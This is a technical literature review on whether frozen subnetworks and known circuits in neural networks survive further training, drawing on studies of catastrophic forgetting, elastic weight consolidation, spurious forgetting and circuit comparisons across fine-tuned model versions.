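Choosing the frozen core by removal-value mostly did not help in these models. When Aguilar froze 40% of the feed-forward neurons in Qwen3-1.7B, cores chosen by removal-value, by DEFT and at random retained about the same amount. The result was the same in VGG-8 with open paths. There were exceptions in ordinary bf16, where removal-value beat random selection by 0.066 with 30% frozen and by 0.042 with 70% frozen.

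Keeping a network's original weights unchanged does not guarantee retention. LoRA changed none of the original weights of Qwen2.5-1.5B, yet retention fell from 0.642 to 0.572. With freezing by drift-value at the same numerical precision, retention was 0.625, even though most of the original feed-forward weights were allowed to change.

### Where the input drift came from

Aguilar also measured how much the inputs to a frozen core of neurons in Qwen3-1.7B changed between the start and end of training. Attention outputs accounted for about 49% of the change and trainable feed-forward neurons for 27%. Most of the rest came from other frozen neurons whose inputs had also changed.

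These shares give a prediction of what freezing attention should achieve. Let D be the total drift, written as one long vector, and let A be the part that attention contributes. If everything else stays the same, removing A leaves

‖D − A‖² = ‖D‖² (1 − 2s + e),

where s is attention's share of the drift (0.491) and e is the squared length of A relative to that of D (about 0.55). The formula predicts a 43% fall in squared drift. When Aguilar froze attention alongside the core, retention loss fell by 57% in one numerical format and 68% in another. A likely reason for the larger effect is that later components also drift less when attention stays put.

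This is some of the best evidence that input drift causes lost abilities, but it isn't conclusive, because attention outputs also reach the model's answer by routes that bypass the frozen core. Freezing attention protects those routes too, so some of the recovered accuracy may come from them rather than from the core.

### A vision transformer learning a new kind of input

The same study trains DINOv3, a pretrained vision transformer, to recognise objects from point clouds (sets of points in three-dimensional space), using a deliberately harsh learning rate ten times the standard. The model's score on images starts at 0.728 and falls to 0.025 after full fine-tuning. It falls to 0.097 with attention frozen, to 0.187 with a random 35.2% of feed-forward weights frozen as well, and to 0.440 when those feed-forward weights are chosen by drift-value instead. All four versions score about 0.87 to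 0.89 on point clouds.

Aguilar also applied DEFT's cut to this model's feed-forward connections. The core retained 0.044 with the connections cut and 0.030 with them kept, so the cut made little difference here, although it had protected DEFT's core in VGG-8. The residual paths remained open in both versions.

Training new components that feed into frozen layers doesn't always damage the network's original abilities. In another version, Aguilar froze the whole original network and added 10% more neurons to each feed-forward layer. The new neurons write into the residual stream, so they could disturb the frozen layers above them, but image accuracy stayed at 0.725 and the model reached 0.868 on point clouds. When adapters with the same number of new parameters were placed after each feed-forward block instead, image accuracy fell to 0.373. Perhaps the added neurons respond mainly to point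 clouds, which would leave the frozen layers' inputs nearly unchanged on images.

### What retained accuracy leaves open

These experiments measure retention by the accuracy of the whole model. For isolated cores in VGG-8, this limitation hardly matters, because the proof establishes that the core's outputs on old inputs stay the same. No such proof covers the transformers, so a score of 0.502 doesn't show whether the frozen weights still serve their original function. Aguilar did not ablate or patch the frozen neurons after training to check.

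Drift-value also doesn't pick out a subnetwork that anyone has studied. It freezes individual weights, so one neuron can have both frozen and trainable weights. It doesn't seem to locate particular abilities either, since calculating the scores from random tokens gave a retention of 0.503, compared with 0.500 for English text in the same set of runs. The method appears to work by limiting disturbance in general, which is useful for keeping a model's abilities but provides little evidence about whether a particular verified circuit would survive.

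### Growing a model on frozen blocks

Bochkov grows a transformer upwards by adding new blocks on top of frozen ones, which avoids input drift altogether. In the nine-layer models, the training loss jumps whenever new blocks are added, then quickly recovers. The frozen blocks compute exactly the same thing before and after each jump, so the jump must come from the new blocks, which start with random weights and scramble the signal on its way to the output layer. Someone watching only the loss might wrongly conclude that the old blocks had been damaged.

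Growing the model this way raised final training perplexity by a similar amount for each kind of token embedding that Bochkov tried. With embeddings made only from the 16 binary digits of each token's ID number, perplexity was 4.16, compared with 3.72 when all the blocks trained together. With learned embeddings that were frozen after the first stage, it was 4.04, compared with 3.77 when everything trained throughout. However, the grown models had only 105 million trainable parameters in the final stage, whereas the jointly trained models had at least 180 million throughout. These results also come from single runs.

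Bochkov found strict freezing too rigid for a longer run that grew a model to 16 layers. Between growth stages, the run trained LoRA adapters with ranks of 797, 531 and 398 across the frozen layers. The model has a width of 1,024, so no attention matrix can have a rank above 1,024. An addition of rank 797 can change most of what such a matrix does, so the early blocks in that model were not effectively frozen.

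Bochkov evaluated the models' overall performance, not the roles of individual blocks, so it is unknown whether the finished nine-layer model still relies on a circuit in its first three blocks in the same way.

### Modules compiled into a host model

Some modules have a known function because somebody constructed them that way. Chawla and Dhiman (2026), in *LM²*, compile a small story generator into 40 layers and place them in front of the 24 layers of Qwen3.5-0.8B, the host. The generator writes one character at a time. Each of its hidden neurons outputs 1 if an integer sum z reaches a threshold θ, and 0 otherwise. The host's feed-forward layers can reproduce this with two ReLU units:

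[z ≥ θ] = ReLU(z − θ + 1) − ReLU(z − θ).

The construction is exact as long as every value is a whole number that bf16 can store, which includes all whole numbers from −256 to 256. In tests, the merged model wrote the same 300 characters as a standalone integer version of the generator, both on its own and after ordinary conversation. The host's continuations were identical to those from before the merge on 15 of 16 prompts.

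Chawla and Dhiman do not train the host after the merge, and no published test appears to train such a host on a new task and then recheck the module. Judging by the design, freezing the compiled layers and the token embedding would preserve the generator's internal computation exactly, because the host's original layers all come later. If training could change the generator's inputs, small errors would matter. With a threshold of 5, a sum that drifts from 4 to 4.3 produces 0.3, which is neither of the values the next layer is designed to receive.

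Further training of the host could make the generator useless even if the generator itself stays exact. The host decides when to call it by scoring "yes" and "no" for each message, and did so correctly on 56 of 60 messages. Training could change those decisions. The generator also depends on the host's original layers adding nothing while it is writing, and on the output layer translating its code into a character. The output layer shares its weights with the embedding, so freezing one freezes the other and would limit what the host could learn.

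A learned module can also take on a second task during further training. *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers* (2024) reports that small models trained on both operations use their addition circuitry for subtraction as well, whether or not they started from the weights of a trained addition model.

*Towards Verifiable Transformers* (Somani, 2026) reports the closest test of what happens when the surrounding network trains around an installed module. The task is to choose a single or double quotation mark to close a quotation. In a modified model about the size of GPT-2 small, Somani replaced two attention heads with short programs that fix which earlier tokens each head reads. This initially caused errors on 23 of 1,280 prompts, and Somani trained the whole model to repair them. After some corrections to the training procedure, the model answered every prompt correctly.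 Both programs were still in place, but removing them changed none of the model's answers.

Most of this alternative route existed before the repair. Without the same two heads, the original model already answered 1,256 of the 1,280 prompts correctly, and training extended the route to the other 24. In a much smaller model, Somani tried to prevent this by training the model to fail when the replaced heads were switched off. Each of those heads then became important on its own, but the mechanism also spread to another head later in the network.

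Researchers have met a similar problem with behaviour that they found in a model rather than installed themselves. *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications* (Wei, Huang and colleagues, 2024) and *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that freezing the neurons or layers associated with refusing harmful requests often failed to preserve refusal, although it helped in milder cases.

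Somani then froze everything except the weights that carry the programs' outputs into the residual stream. With the programs off, these weights have no effect and the rest of the model behaves exactly as it did before training, so training cannot create a new bypass. The model again answered all 1,280 prompts correctly, but it still answered 1,256 correctly with both programs off because the original bypass remained. The guarantee also holds only while the rest of the host stays frozen, so it doesn't cover teaching the host a new task.

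## Forgetting studies: lost behaviour and surviving mechanism

Most research on how fine-tuning affects old abilities measures accuracy, as Aguilar did. Catastrophic forgetting is a severe loss of old abilities after training on new data. Several studies have investigated whether a model that forgets in this way has lost the mechanism behind the ability or has only stopped turning the mechanism's output into the right answer.

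### Why training on new data damages old abilities

If none of the training examples come from the old task, damage to that task doesn't raise the loss, so gradient descent does nothing to correct it. Let g_old and g_new be the gradients of the old and new losses. One training step of size η on the new task changes the old loss by approximately

−η g_old · g_new.

If the gradients point in similar directions, the old task improves too. If they point in opposing directions, it gets worse.

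For a network that has finished learning the old task, g_old is close to zero, so this formula predicts almost no change at first. The old loss still rises because of its curvature, by about ½η² g_newᵀ H g_new per step, where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the old loss. Once the network has moved away from its old minimum, g_old is no longer close to zero and the first formula matters again.

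A single layer shows how one example interferes with another. Suppose the layer computes h = Wk, and a training step on a new input k_b has error δ, the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output. The step changes W by −η δ k_bᵀ, so the output for an old input k_a changes by

−η (k_b · k_a) δ.

If k_a is (1, 0) and k_b is (0.6, 0.8), their overlap is 0.6. Training only on the new example then moves the old example's output in the same direction as the new example's, and 60% as far. The old output stays unchanged only if the two inputs are at right angles.

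### From catastrophic interference to elastic weight consolidation

McCloskey and Cohen described the problem in 1989 and called it catastrophic interference. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting Is Not Catastrophic*, trace evidence that some of the loss is superficial to Hinton and Plaut, who showed in 1987 that rehearsing some of a network's old associations can restore others.

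The best-known remedy is elastic weight consolidation, which Kirkpatrick and colleagues published in 2017. It adds a penalty to the new task's loss:

L(θ) = L_new(θ) + (λ/2) Σᵢ Fᵢ (θᵢ − θᵢ*)².

Here θᵢ* is the value of weight i after the old task, Fᵢ is its Fisher score on the old data, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Near the old minimum, the Fisher score approximates the curvature of the old loss in the direction of that weight, so the penalty estimates how much moving the weights would raise the old loss. Unlike PackNet, which freezes the old weights, this method only penalizes changes to them.

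The estimate treats each weight separately, which can make it badly wrong. Suppose the old loss is ½(w₁ + w₂ − 2)², so only the sum of the two weights matters. Starting from the minimum, raising both weights by d increases the loss by 2d², but with λ = 1 the penalty is only d². Raising one by d and lowering the other by d leaves the loss unchanged, yet the penalty is again d². If the loss depended on the sum of 100 weights in the same way, raising them all by d would increase the loss by 100 times the penalty.

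The penalty also protects the network's answers on the old data, not any particular mechanism. If a circuit has a backup that takes over when it fails, changing the circuit's weights might barely affect those answers. The weights would then have low Fisher scores, and training could change them with little penalty. The network can lose even the old answers, as happened in Mobahi and Bartlett's transfer from objects to digits.

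### A thin wrapper over an old capability

Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, looked inside small models to see whether an ability that seemed lost was really gone. They built some models with Tracr, a tool that compiles a short program into transformer weights, so they knew the mechanism before any training. One compiled model counts the a's in a string. They also trained ordinary transformers with about 3 million parameters on five kinds of task, such as counting letters and finding their positions in strings from an artificial grammar.

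They then fine-tuned both kinds of model to count the letter b. In some runs, the fine-tuning strings contained a shortcut. For the trained models, each string had exactly one more b than a, so a model could count the b's by counting the a's and adding one. Jain and colleagues call a small addition of this kind a wrapper. In the earlier notation for frozen subnetworks, the old computation g survives and training changes the reader r.

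The clearest case is a trained model for which 99.9% of the counting examples before fine-tuning involved counting a's. After 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on the shortcut at a learning rate of 0.000001, its accuracy at counting a's on strings without the shortcut fell from 100% to 2.3%. It counted b's correctly on 99.9% of strings with the shortcut, but on none without it. So it had clearly not learned to count b's, and there is good evidence that it had not forgotten how to count a's either. Someone who tested it only on strings like those in the fine-tuning data would conclude the opposite on both points.

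Some of that evidence comes from pruning. Jain and colleagues multiplied each weight by its gradient to estimate which neurons' removal would most reduce the loss on the old task. In models fine-tuned with low learning rates, setting just 5 to 15 neurons to zero restored much of the old ability and reduced performance on the new task. In a compiled model, removing a single weight improved accuracy at counting a's by over 60%. The search uses examples of the old task, so it could favour deletions that happen to help, but it is hard to see how deleting a few neurons without retraining could create a working counter.

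They also trained linear probes on the output of each transformer block. In most settings, a probe could read the number of a's about as well from the fine-tuned model as from the original. Probe accuracy dropped when they used a higher learning rate to fine-tune a model that had rarely been trained to count b's. Probes alone would be weak evidence, but the pruning results point to the same explanation.

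The shortcut makes this result less surprising, because a model that answers "the number of a's plus one" must still count a's. Jain and colleagues therefore tried a harder case, training models to answer with the number of b's whenever the prompt asked for the number of a's. The models relearned the old task about as quickly as after ordinary fine-tuning, and probes could still usually read the number of a's.

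### How quickly the old ability comes back

To measure relearning, Jain and colleagues fine-tuned the models a second time, on the original task. They call this reverse fine-tuning. The comparison model had learned to count b's but never a's.

According to their abstract, the old capability returns after only a few gradient steps, but the number varies a lot. Models that had often practised counting b's before fine-tuning recovered in 100 to 1,000 steps. Models that had rarely done so took about 3,000, a modest advantage over the comparison model's 4,500, although the comparison model also needed a higher learning rate.

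Sometimes a different prompt restores the lost behaviour without retraining. In another experiment, the model learned several names for the counting task, and fine-tuning used only one of them. The model then failed to count a's when the prompt used that name. It still counted them perfectly when the prompt used another name, if counting b's had been common enough in its training before fine-tuning.

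Jain and colleagues found a similar pattern in 91-million-parameter models that write children's stories. They fine-tuned them to stop including plot twists, in one version by pairing requests for a twist with stories that had none. After this training, 12% of stories had a twist, and 30 steps of reverse fine-tuning raised the share to 56%. A control model that had never seen a story with a twist also started at 12% but reached only 31% in the same number of steps. After 3,000 steps the control was slightly ahead, at 81% compared with 75%. These figures come from a classifier with 92% accuracy, so small differences mean little.

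Fine-tuning can also destroy a mechanism. When Jain and colleagues fine-tuned the compiled counter at a learning rate of 0.01, reverse fine-tuning at a much lower rate could revive the original mechanism, but after fine-tuning at 0.1 it could not. Another compiled model finds the fifth-largest letter in a string by first sorting the letters. Its sorting step survived fine-tuning at a learning rate of 0.0001 but not at 0.001 or above. So the finding that fine-tuning only adds a wrapper applies to low learning rates, and how low the rate must be depends on the mechanism.

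The compiled models in this study resemble trained ones only loosely, since they have a single attention head per layer, no normalisation and mostly zero weights. Training such sparse weights was unstable, so Jain and colleagues first added a little random noise to them. They also used a simpler optimiser than for the trained models, so the learning rates aren't directly comparable. Compiled models are useful because their original mechanism is known for certain. But a compiled program is probably much easier to wrap or to break cleanly than a circuit that shares its heads with many other tasks. The trained models, which also showed the wrapper pattern, are better evidence about ordinary networks.

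### Forgetting that reverses itself

Palit and colleagues (October 2026) found that a model can recover forgotten facts while it continues training only on new facts. Earlier researchers used the term "spurious forgetting" for cases where knowledge seems lost but is still stored. Palit and colleagues use a very small model to explain one form of it.

The small model stores facts as pairs of a key (what the fact is about) and a value (the answer). Each key is

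kᵢ = √α μ + √(1 − α) eᵢ,

where μ is a direction that all keys share, eᵢ is a random direction specific to the fact, and α sets how much the keys have in common. The model computes a hidden state hᵢ = W₁kᵢ, rescales it to a fixed length, and uses a second matrix W₂ to score the possible answers. It first learns two sets of facts, A and B, whose answers come from different halves of a 32-word vocabulary. It then trains only on new facts whose answers come from B's half.

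Recall of A goes through three phases:

1. In the collapse, it falls from nearly 100% to 17%, before the model has learned the new facts.
2. In the recovery, it climbs back to about 55%, with no further training on A.
3. In the erosion, it declines slowly and doesn't return.

The collapse follows from the overlap formula for a single layer. Any two keys overlap by about α, so every new fact pushes every old hidden state. The errors on the new facts initially have something in common, because all their answers lie in one half of the vocabulary. To a good approximation, each old hidden state h_a therefore moves at the same rate,

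dh_a/dt = −α δ̄,

where δ̄ is the average error over the new facts. With α = 0.5 and 128 new facts, the shared part of the errors affects each hidden state with weight 0.5, whereas a new fact's own error affects its own state with weight 1/128. The common shift is therefore much faster than the learning of individual facts.

The common shift makes answers from B's half of the vocabulary score highest, but it barely changes how the facts of A differ from one another. When recall of A was at its lowest, the correct answer still ranked first within A's half of the vocabulary for 93% of A's facts. When Palit and colleagues removed the part of the change in W₁ that acts on the shared direction, recall of A rose from 17% to 100%.

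Normalisation, the rescaling step, drives the recovery. Let s be the size of the common shift and σ the size of the part of a hidden state that is specific to one fact. Palit and colleagues derive

ds/dt = α√d · σ(σγ_sh − sγ_ind) / (s² + σ²)^(3/2),

where d is the number of dimensions. The quantity γ_sh measures how much the shared direction favours the correct answers to the new facts over the model's current predictions, and γ_ind measures the same for the fact-specific parts. Early in training, the fact-specific parts point to wrong answers, so γ_ind is negative and the shift grows. A larger shift helps at this stage because the fixed length leaves less room for those misleading parts. Once the model has learned the new facts individually, γ_ind becomes positive. The shift now gets in the way, and training reduces it. Without normalisation, the equation is just ds/dt = αγ_sh, so nothing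 pulls the shift back and the collapse is permanent.

Erosion, by contrast, comes from small, random overlaps between the fact-specific parts of the keys, which push each old fact in its own direction. No term in the equations reverses this drift. When Palit and colleagues blocked the shared direction throughout training, the collapse disappeared, but the model retained the old facts no better in the end.

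Replaying some old facts also helped mainly with the collapse in recall. Continuing to train on 16 of the 128 facts in A raised the lowest recall of the other 112 from 17% to 50%, but raised their final recall only from 54% to 62%. A good score on the replayed facts would therefore be weak evidence that the network still recalls the rest.

### The same accuracy at three different points

Palit and colleagues repeated the experiment with transformers that learn the biographies of invented people. In a version with MLP blocks, recall of A fell to 53%, recovered to 93% and then declined to 75%. Recall was therefore 75% at three points, but accuracy alone doesn't reveal the cause at each one. During the initial fall and the recovery, the common shift hid most of the missing facts, whereas by the end fact-specific drift was the larger change.

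Subtracting the average change in the answer scores does distinguish them. At the lowest point of the collapse, this correction raised recall from 53% to 99%. It doesn't remove the slow decline caused by fact-specific drift.

A test of the facts in B alone would also be misleading, because it would pass even though the model's internal values had changed a great deal. The keys in A and B share a part, so in the small model the common shift moves the hidden states of both sets. But the shift favours the half of the vocabulary that contains B's answers, so recall of B hardly changes during the collapse.

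In a transformer without MLP blocks, most of the common shift came from the weights that determine what attention heads write into the residual stream. Restoring those weights to their old values removed 84% of the shift, while restoring the weights that determine which positions the heads attend to removed 11%. Someone who compared only attention patterns before and after training could therefore miss most of the change.

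### Recovering facts in OLMo 2 1B

Palit and colleagues then fine-tuned OLMo 2 1B, an open language model with about 1 billion parameters, on new facts and tracked 422 facts on which it initially scored 87%. In one set of runs, the new facts were about invented people with randomly assigned employers, cities, countries and languages. In the other, they were about real products and their manufacturers.

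At several points they made a temporary copy of the model and edited its weights. For each weight matrix in the transformer blocks, they calculated the change since the start of fine-tuning and removed its largest singular component. This is the single pattern that accounts for the most change, typically about 15% of the change's squared size.

| New facts | Training steps | Old facts recalled | Old facts after edit | New facts recalled | New facts after edit |
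|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented people | 80 | 28% | 77% | 3% | 1% |
| Invented people | 400 | 38% | 70% | 90% | 40% |
| Real products | 80 | 73% | 88% | 46% | 25% |
| Real products | 400 | 55% | 79% | 100% | 66% |

Removing a random component of the same size had no effect on the old facts. The edited model loses many of the new facts, so Palit and colleagues tested whether the edit simply returns the model to an earlier stage of training. They compared models with equal recall of the new facts. In the product runs, when the edited model recalled 66% of the new facts, it recalled 79% of the old ones. The unedited model had recalled 72% of the old facts when it first reached 66% on the new ones.

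Continued training brought back some old facts in the runs with invented people, but not in the runs with real products. Palit and colleagues suggest that this is because a product's name often hints at its manufacturer, so a shared direction stays useful for the new facts and training does not remove it. This explanation is plausible but not established, because the two sets of facts also differ in other ways and the runs used only one model.

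The old score also rose from 87% to about 93% in the first 30 steps before it fell. Fine-tuning on documents full of facts had made answers in general more likely. For the facts it newly got right, the model had already ranked the right answer above the other possible answers, but had given a higher probability to a continuation that wasn't an answer, so it hadn't relearned any of these facts.

These experiments show that the weights still hold most of the old associations. Palit and colleagues did not compare circuits, so their results leave open whether the model retrieves those associations through the same heads and neurons as before.

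### A large-scale analysis with weak support

*Mechanistic Analysis of Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models During Continual Fine-tuning* (Imanov, January 2026) makes much broader claims. It reports that fine-tuning severely disrupts 15% to 23% of attention heads, shifts the representations in middle layers and flattens the loss around old solutions, and that freezing attention reduces forgetting by 64%. These results would be some of the most relevant evidence available if they were reliable, because the six models tested are far larger than those in other studies.

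There are strong reasons to doubt these findings. Imanov reports fine-tuning three of the models, GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, through their providers' interfaces, which don't normally let customers freeze chosen layers or read gradients, attention weights and internal activations. Yet the paper reports the freezing result for all model sizes and doesn't explain how Imanov could have obtained the necessary data from the closed models.

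The paper is also inconsistent. It reports the worst forgetting for sequences of dissimilar tasks, but also reports that forgetting increases with task similarity (correlation 0.87). It describes models of up to 1.5 trillion parameters, but later says the experiments went up to 400 billion. It reports a fall from 89.3% to 67.2% as an absolute loss of 24.8%, but the difference is 22.1 points.

Some of Imanov's claims may still be true. For example, Aguilar also found that freezing attention helps. But that evidence comes from Aguilar's experiments, and Imanov's figures shouldn't count for much until someone reproduces them on open models.

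### Why reinforcement learning often forgets less

The training method also affects how much a model forgets. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to reproduce answers supplied by someone else. Online reinforcement learning scores the model's own answers and makes the high-scoring ones more likely. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld et al., 2025) argues that a model forgets more the further its answers on the new task move from the original model's, and that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting because it tends to move them less.

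They measure this distance by KL divergence, which is the average logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities that two models give to the same answers. Suppose a model gives probability 0.3 to one correct answer, 0.1 to a second correct answer and 0.6 to wrong ones. The smallest change that makes it always correct keeps the two correct answers in proportion, at 0.75 and 0.25. Averaged over the new model's answers, the divergence is ln(1/0.4), or about 0.92. If supervised examples always use the second answer, the model will learn to give it probability 1, and the divergence is ln(1/0.1), or about 2.30. Both new models are always correct, but the second is much further from the original.

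The evidence that KL divergence predicts forgetting in general is mixed. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, gives an R² of 0.96 for the relationship that Shenfeld and colleagues found, which would mean that divergence accounts for nearly all the variation in forgetting. But according to *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026), Shenfeld and colleagues established divergence as the best predictor using a simple network on a task similar to recognising handwritten digits. That paper tested the idea on two language models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, and found that more divergence went with more forgetting on one dataset but often with less on another. Each correlation used only six data points, so neither result is firm. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) also found less forgetting with reinforcement learning,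 but the correlation between divergence and forgetting across its language-model runs was only 0.52 (an R² of about 0.27).

The measure uses only prompts from the new task, so it could stay low while the model's answers to old prompts change a lot. *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) argues that limiting divergence on the current task prevents forgetting only if the new data is close enough to the old. It proves a bound on the loss of old performance based on divergence on the old task, but calculating that divergence requires access to old data.

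The comparison also depends on each method's target. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) analyses a simplified model in which the optimum of supervised training on new examples alone contains none of the old behaviour. If a fraction λ of the examples are old, the optimum keeps a share λ of that behaviour. The reinforcement-learning target in the same analysis explicitly includes the old behaviour. The difference in forgetting therefore comes partly from the choice of target, as *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) points out.

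Even a reliable link between divergence and forgetting would describe only the model's answers, not its mechanisms. Shenfeld and colleagues acknowledge that they can't explain mechanistically why larger shifts disrupt old knowledge. However, *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning preserved more of the original circuit than supervised fine-tuning did in a 3-billion-parameter model.

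## Circuits compared before and after fine-tuning

Comparing a model's answers before and after fine-tuning doesn't show whether it still uses the same heads, so several groups have compared the circuits themselves. They find a circuit in one version of a model, then test a later version in one or more of three ways: running the old circuit on its own, searching for the circuit again from scratch, or copying activations from one version into the other.

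The known circuits mostly remained recognisable after further training unrelated to their task. Training on a circuit's own task strengthened some circuits and changed others a lot, apparently depending on whether the model could already do the task.

### Entity tracking after training on conversations and arithmetic

*Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2024) studies how Llama-7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters, keeps track of which object is where. Each prompt lists the contents of seven boxes ("The apple is in Box F, the computer is in Box Q" and so on) and ends with "Box F contains the". Llama-7B is right 66% of the time, compared with 14% for choosing one of the seven objects at random.

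They traced this ability to 72 of the model's 1,024 attention heads, although the count includes a head once for each token position where it matters. The circuit has four groups of heads:

- Five structure readers collect information where the prompt first mentions the box in question.
- Twenty position detectors, at the box's label in the final question, work out where in the list the right object is.
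- Seven position transmitters carry this position to the last token.
- Forty value fetchers use the position to attend to the object and copy it into the answer.

The evidence that the circuit passes along a position comes from activation patching. Suppose the answer to one prompt is the third object in its list. Copying the position heads' activations from that prompt into another makes the model tend to name the third object in the second prompt's list, even though the two prompts share no objects or labels. The role of the structure readers is less certain, because Prakash and colleagues inferred it only from where those heads attend.

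They then tested the same 72 heads, without any adjustment, in three fine-tuned versions of Llama-7B. Vicuna-7B was fine-tuned on conversations with users. Goat-7B was fine-tuned on arithmetic using LoRA, and FLoat-7B on the same arithmetic by updating every weight. In each test, they replaced the output of each attention head outside the 72 with that head's average output and left all the MLP blocks running.

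| Model | Full model's accuracy | Circuit's accuracy | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | 0.66 | 0.66 | 1.00 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.97 |
| Goat-7B | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.89 |
| FLoat-7B | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.88 |

Random sets of heads of the same size scored almost zero in all four models, so the result is specific to these heads. The circuit did about as well in FLoat-7B as in Goat-7B, so LoRA made little difference.

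After arithmetic training, the circuit's accuracy in Goat-7B rose from 0.66 to 0.73, but its faithfulness fell from 1.00 to 0.89. Faithfulness is the circuit's accuracy divided by the full model's, and the full model improved more, to 0.82. If training had instead halved both accuracies, faithfulness would have stayed at 1.00. A comparison across checkpoints therefore needs the circuit's own accuracy as well as the ratio.

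Prakash and colleagues also searched for circuits in Goat-7B and FLoat-7B from scratch. They found a 175-head circuit in each model, and 54 of the original 72 heads reappeared in each. If the search had picked heads at random, keeping the size of each group, only about four would have reappeared. Of the 18 original heads missing from each new circuit, 13 were value fetchers.

They interpret the larger circuits as evidence that fine-tuning adds components. Fine-tuning certainly changed how much the extra heads matter, but they were probably not all new, for two reasons. Before pruning, the search kept the 90 strongest candidates in Llama-7B and the 200 strongest in the arithmetic models, so the difference in size partly reflects that choice. Also, when they ran Goat-7B's 175-head circuit inside the original Llama-7B, it scored 0.77, better than both the 72-head circuit and the full model.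 So at least some of the extra heads must have been able to help with the task before any arithmetic training. FLoat-7B's circuit scored only 0.69 in Llama-7B, so the evidence from that model is weaker.

The arithmetic models may also depend less on any one set of heads. Disabling the 40 value fetchers in the full Llama-7B cut its accuracy from 0.66 to 0.19. Disabling all 68 value fetchers of the newly found circuits left Goat-7B with an accuracy of 0.41 and FLoat-7B with 0.51. Other heads could presumably fetch the object instead.

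### Copying activations from one model into another

To find out which step had improved, Prakash and colleagues introduced cross-model activation patching. Ordinary activation patching usually copies a value between two prompts in one model. The cross-model version keeps the prompt the same and copies the value between two models:

1. Run Goat-7B on a prompt and save the outputs of, say, its value fetchers.
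2. Run Llama-7B on the same prompt, but replace the outputs of the same heads with the saved ones.
3. Compare Llama-7B's accuracy with and without the replacement.

Llama-7B reached the full accuracy of either arithmetic model when given the outputs of that model's value fetchers. The position transmitters' outputs also helped, but less. This is good evidence that the models still share a format, because Llama-7B's later layers could use values the arithmetic models had produced. Fine-tuning could have rotated or rescaled those values enough to make them unusable by those layers.

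The experiment is less informative about what fine-tuning changed. A value fetcher's output depends on its own weights and on everything upstream, so copying outputs from Goat-7B can't show whether the value fetchers themselves improved or only received better inputs. Giving Llama-7B's inputs to Goat-7B's value fetchers would help separate the two explanations, as would moving only the heads' weights between the models.

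These three models are also only a mild test of whether a circuit survives fine-tuning. Entity tracking improved or stayed level in all of them, so they don't show what happens to a circuit when the ability it supports declines. Prakash and colleagues say that more tasks and models are needed to show whether such stability is typical.

### Three hundred billion tokens of pre-training

Individual heads appear less stable over pre-training, which is longer than fine-tuning. In the Pythia models that Tigges and colleagues followed, heads gained and lost roles while the overall algorithm for the indirect-object task stayed the same. Whether that counts as survival depends on how they measured the algorithm.

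At each checkpoint, the researchers identified the heads that behaved like name movers or another known type and whose removal hurt performance. They then measured how much each step of the algorithm depended on the step before it. For example, if cutting off every earlier head's influence on the name movers lowers the model's preference for the right name by 2 units, and cutting off only the influence of the heads that suppress the repeated name lowers it by 1.2, that step scores 60%. Across models from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters, the scores were generally above 50%, and above 70% for the heads that directly produce the answer. None changed dramatically once the circuit had formed.

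The method chooses the heads afresh each time and, by design, ignores which heads they are. Its results therefore don't show whether a particular head kept its role, which anyone monitoring or editing that head would need to know.

Tigges and colleagues also tracked which components made up the circuits for four tasks. They measured overlap with Jaccard similarity, the number of components two circuits share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. Circuits tended to be more stable in the larger models than in the 70- and 160-million-parameter models. Even so, the circuit for choosing "he" or "she" changed significantly late in training. Circuit sizes also fluctuated sometimes, with no clear pattern.

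Unlike fine-tuning, continued pre-training uses equally broad text throughout. The old ability therefore keeps reducing the loss, and when one head loses its role, training can make another head take over.

### Conversion to masked diffusion

*Mechanism Shift During Post-training from Autoregressive to Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Kong, Lee and Jo, 2026) examines a more drastic kind of further training, in which an autoregressive model is converted into a masked diffusion model. An autoregressive model, the ordinary kind of language model, writes from left to right using only the text so far. A masked diffusion model starts with blanks and fills them in over several passes, using the text on both sides. Developers sometimes convert an existing autoregressive model because training a diffusion model from scratch is expensive. The paper compares two 7-billion-parameter models before and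 after conversion: Qwen2.5-7B, which became Dream, and LLaMA-2-7B, which became DiffuLLaMA.

The comparison used four tasks. The indirect-object task and a task about choosing a later year can both be solved from the text so far. Countdown, which requires writing an arithmetic expression that reaches a target number, and infilling, which requires supplying a missing phrase in the middle of a text, depend on the whole sequence. For each model and task, the comparison kept the 1,000 edges (connections between components) with the largest estimated effect on the answer.

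They report the overlap as Jaccard similarity, J. Two sets of 1,000 edges share 2,000 × J/(1 + J) edges, so the 0.193 they found for indirect objects in the Qwen pair means that the two sets share about 320 edges. The table converts all their figures this way and also gives the average layer of the important components, weighted by estimated effect.

| Task | Qwen to Dream: shared edges | Average layer | LLaMA to DiffuLLaMA: shared edges | Average layer |
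|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 320 | 17.5 → 20.4 | 160 | 18.2 → 19.8 |
| Later year | 450 | 18.7 → 14.4 | 100 | 17.3 → 11.7 |
| Countdown | 16 | 16.5 → 4.8 | 62 | 17.1 → 5.3 |
| Infilling | 370 | 13.7 → 3.8 | 35 | 13.1 → 3.9 |

Models of this size have hundreds of thousands of possible edges, so two circuits would share only a few by chance. On Countdown, the Qwen pair kept 16 of 1,000 edges, a nearly complete replacement, while Dream solved 48% of the problems and Qwen solved 24%.

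Kong and colleagues conclude that conversion preserves the old computation where it still suits the task and reorganises it elsewhere. The depth figures support this well, since only the circuits for the two whole-sequence tasks moved to the first few layers, and they did so in both pairs. The edge counts are weaker evidence, because infilling kept more edges than the indirect-object task in the Qwen pair.

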